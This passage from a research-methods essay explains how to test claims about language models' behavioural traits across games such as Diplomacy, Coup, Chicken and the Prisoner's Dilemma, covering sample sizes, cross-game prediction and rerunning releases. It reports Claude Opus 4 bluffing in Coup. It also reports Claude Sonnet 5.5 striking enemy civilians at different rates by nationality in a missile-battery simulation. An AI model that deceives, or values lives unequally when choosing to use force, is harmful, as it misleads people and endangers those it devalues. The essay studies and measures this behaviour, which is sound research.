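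Researchers can also test the claim by keeping the same model version and changing the game. Imran ran repeated games of Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold cards that the others cannot see, with six models including Claude Opus 4. Despite its reputation for never betraying anyone, Claude Opus 4 bluffed in Coup, though usually without success. This is compatible with its loyalty in Diplomacy, because bluffing about a hidden card is part of Coup and breaks no promise. It may be fair to describe Claude Opus 4 as loyal to allies in Diplomacy, but calling it honest would be too broad.

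### Models with the same family name

Mammadli and colleagues give the clearest evidence against judging a model by others in its family. In Chicken, the 3B and 30B Granite models never dared in about 2,700 rounds each, while the 8B model dared in 96% of rounds. Someone who had tested only the 3B and 30B models would have confidently predicted that the 8B model would not dare either. An all-or-nothing difference like this could also come from a preference for an option's label or position, so it does not prove that the 8B model is bold.

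Knowing a model's family is sometimes useful. When the ten models' average scores are grouped by family, family accounts for an estimated 54% or so of the variance between models in Cournot Duopoly and none in Chicken. The Cournot estimate is high because both Llama models earned high profits and all three Granite models earned fairly low ones. With only four families, the estimates are rough, and even the Cournot result could be chance (p = 0.07).

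Fitoussi's missile-battery test shows the same problem among recent models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck in 3 of 32 cases when they were Israeli, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Iranian. Fitoussi notes that the pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, but his heading is still "Claude doesn't value all lives equally".

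With 32 runs for each nationality, a gap as large as Sonnet's would almost certainly have shown up in Opus, so its absence is probably not due to chance. A gap of 20 or 30 points could still go unnoticed, so Opus might have a much milder version of the same tendency.

Fitoussi also swapped the countries' roles. Claude struck China in 10 of 12 cases when playing the United States, and struck the United States in none of 12 when playing China. This is good evidence that the tendency persists when the roles change. The model was presumably Sonnet 5.5 again, so the result adds no evidence about other Claude models.

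Newer versions can differ from older ones just as much. In the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated on 63% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 85%. That 22-point rise is far larger than the gap of about 2 points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in the same setup. Part of the rise may be due to the populations evolving differently, which meant the older and newer models faced different mixes of opponents.

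Payne and Alloui-Cros also published Gemini's results against two particular strategies, which removes that problem:

| Opponent | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (changes its move after a bad result) | 61% cooperation (38 matches) | 79% (20 matches) |
| Grim Trigger (defects for good after one defection) | 68% (34 matches) | 70% (20 matches) |

The newer model cooperated 18 percentage points more often against the first strategy. If its cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 30 points between matches, the standard error of that rise would be about 8 points. Its cooperation rate hardly changed against Grim Trigger. Gemini has therefore become more cooperative against some opponents, but perhaps not against others.

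### Predicting the order in a second game

A researcher can test a general claim by using it to predict how the models will behave in a second game. Before running that game, they write down which behaviour they will count and which model they expect to show more of it. The second game should offer the same kind of choice in a different form. For example, if the claim is that model A breaks promises more often than model B, the first game could be Diplomacy and the second a negotiation over a supply contract.

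Two games that seem to measure the same trait can give conflicting results. Mammadli and colleagues use the name "risk appetite" both for daring in Chicken and for hunting the stag in Stag Hunt, where a hunter gets nothing if the other player doesn't join in. Their published summary of how the measures vary together implies a correlation of about −0.5 between the two across ten models, so models that dared more in Chicken tended to take less risk in Stag Hunt. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.19, so the true correlation could be zero, but a strong positive one is unlikely. Hunting the stag also requires trust in the other player, and a model that dares in Chicken may simply expect the worst of others.

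If the claim compares just two models and the researcher has predicted the direction of the difference in advance, a one-sided test is legitimate. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 70% then takes about 73 episodes per model, instead of the 93 needed for a two-sided test. One correct prediction is still weak evidence of a general trait, since a guess has an even chance of picking the right model. Guessing the direction correctly in all of five new games would happen only once in 32 times.

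With several models, the researcher can predict the whole order. The researcher needs at least four models for a perfect prediction to be significant at the 5% level, because four models have 24 possible orders and a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right.

A perfect order is a lot to ask, though. If models carry their behaviour from game to game about as much as Mischel's book found in people, with a correlation of 0.3, only about 60% of pairs will keep their order. Detecting correlations of this kind takes a surprising number of models:

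| True correlation between the two games | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

These numbers hold only if each model's rate is known exactly in both games. With a reliability of 0.8 in each game, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.4, and the number of models needed rises from 29 to 47. Few laboratories can test that many, and models from one family are not fully independent. Most researchers will do better comparing a few specific models in several new games than estimating a correlation from eight or ten models in one new game.

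### Rerunning the same episodes for each release

A claim about a model needs to include the exact version, the date of the episodes and the settings, such as the temperature. In Imran's list of models, "claude-opus-4-20250514" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" include a release date, but "gemini-2.5-pro" does not. A provider can update the model behind an undated name without changing the name.

The researcher reruns a fixed set of episodes with the same prompts, harness and opponents to find out whether a new release keeps the character. Hand-written strategies such as Tit for Tat are useful opponents because they never change. Saved copies of open-weight models are the next best choice. If the opponents are current commercial models, an update to one of them could be mistaken for a change in the model under test.

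Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes 93 episodes with each version, but a large first batch reduces the number needed with later versions. If the researcher has already run 400 episodes with the old version, about 53 with the new one are enough.

In some games, running enough episodes costs little. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* places models in a text world whose characters remember how the player has treated them. It tested 13 models in a total of 650 runs for $99.59, or about 15 cents per run. At that rate, 93 episodes would cost about $14, compared with nearly $1,500 in Liang's battle royale. CrucibleBench's average of 50 runs per model would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to about 57%.

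It also helps to rerun one open-weight model alongside every new release. Its files don't change, so if its behaviour shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the harness or the opponents must have changed. Subtracting its shift from the new release's shift corrects for this. However, like comparing two models' responses to a deadline, this can take about 173 episodes for each model on each occasion, so it may be better to find the fault and repeat the run.

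The researcher should compare each new release with the original version as well as with its predecessor. Three successive rises of 7 points would each probably go undetected with 93 episodes, but they add up to 21 points. The researcher should also keep some scenarios unpublished, because a later model may have been trained on the published ones, which could change its behaviour in those scenarios but nowhere else.
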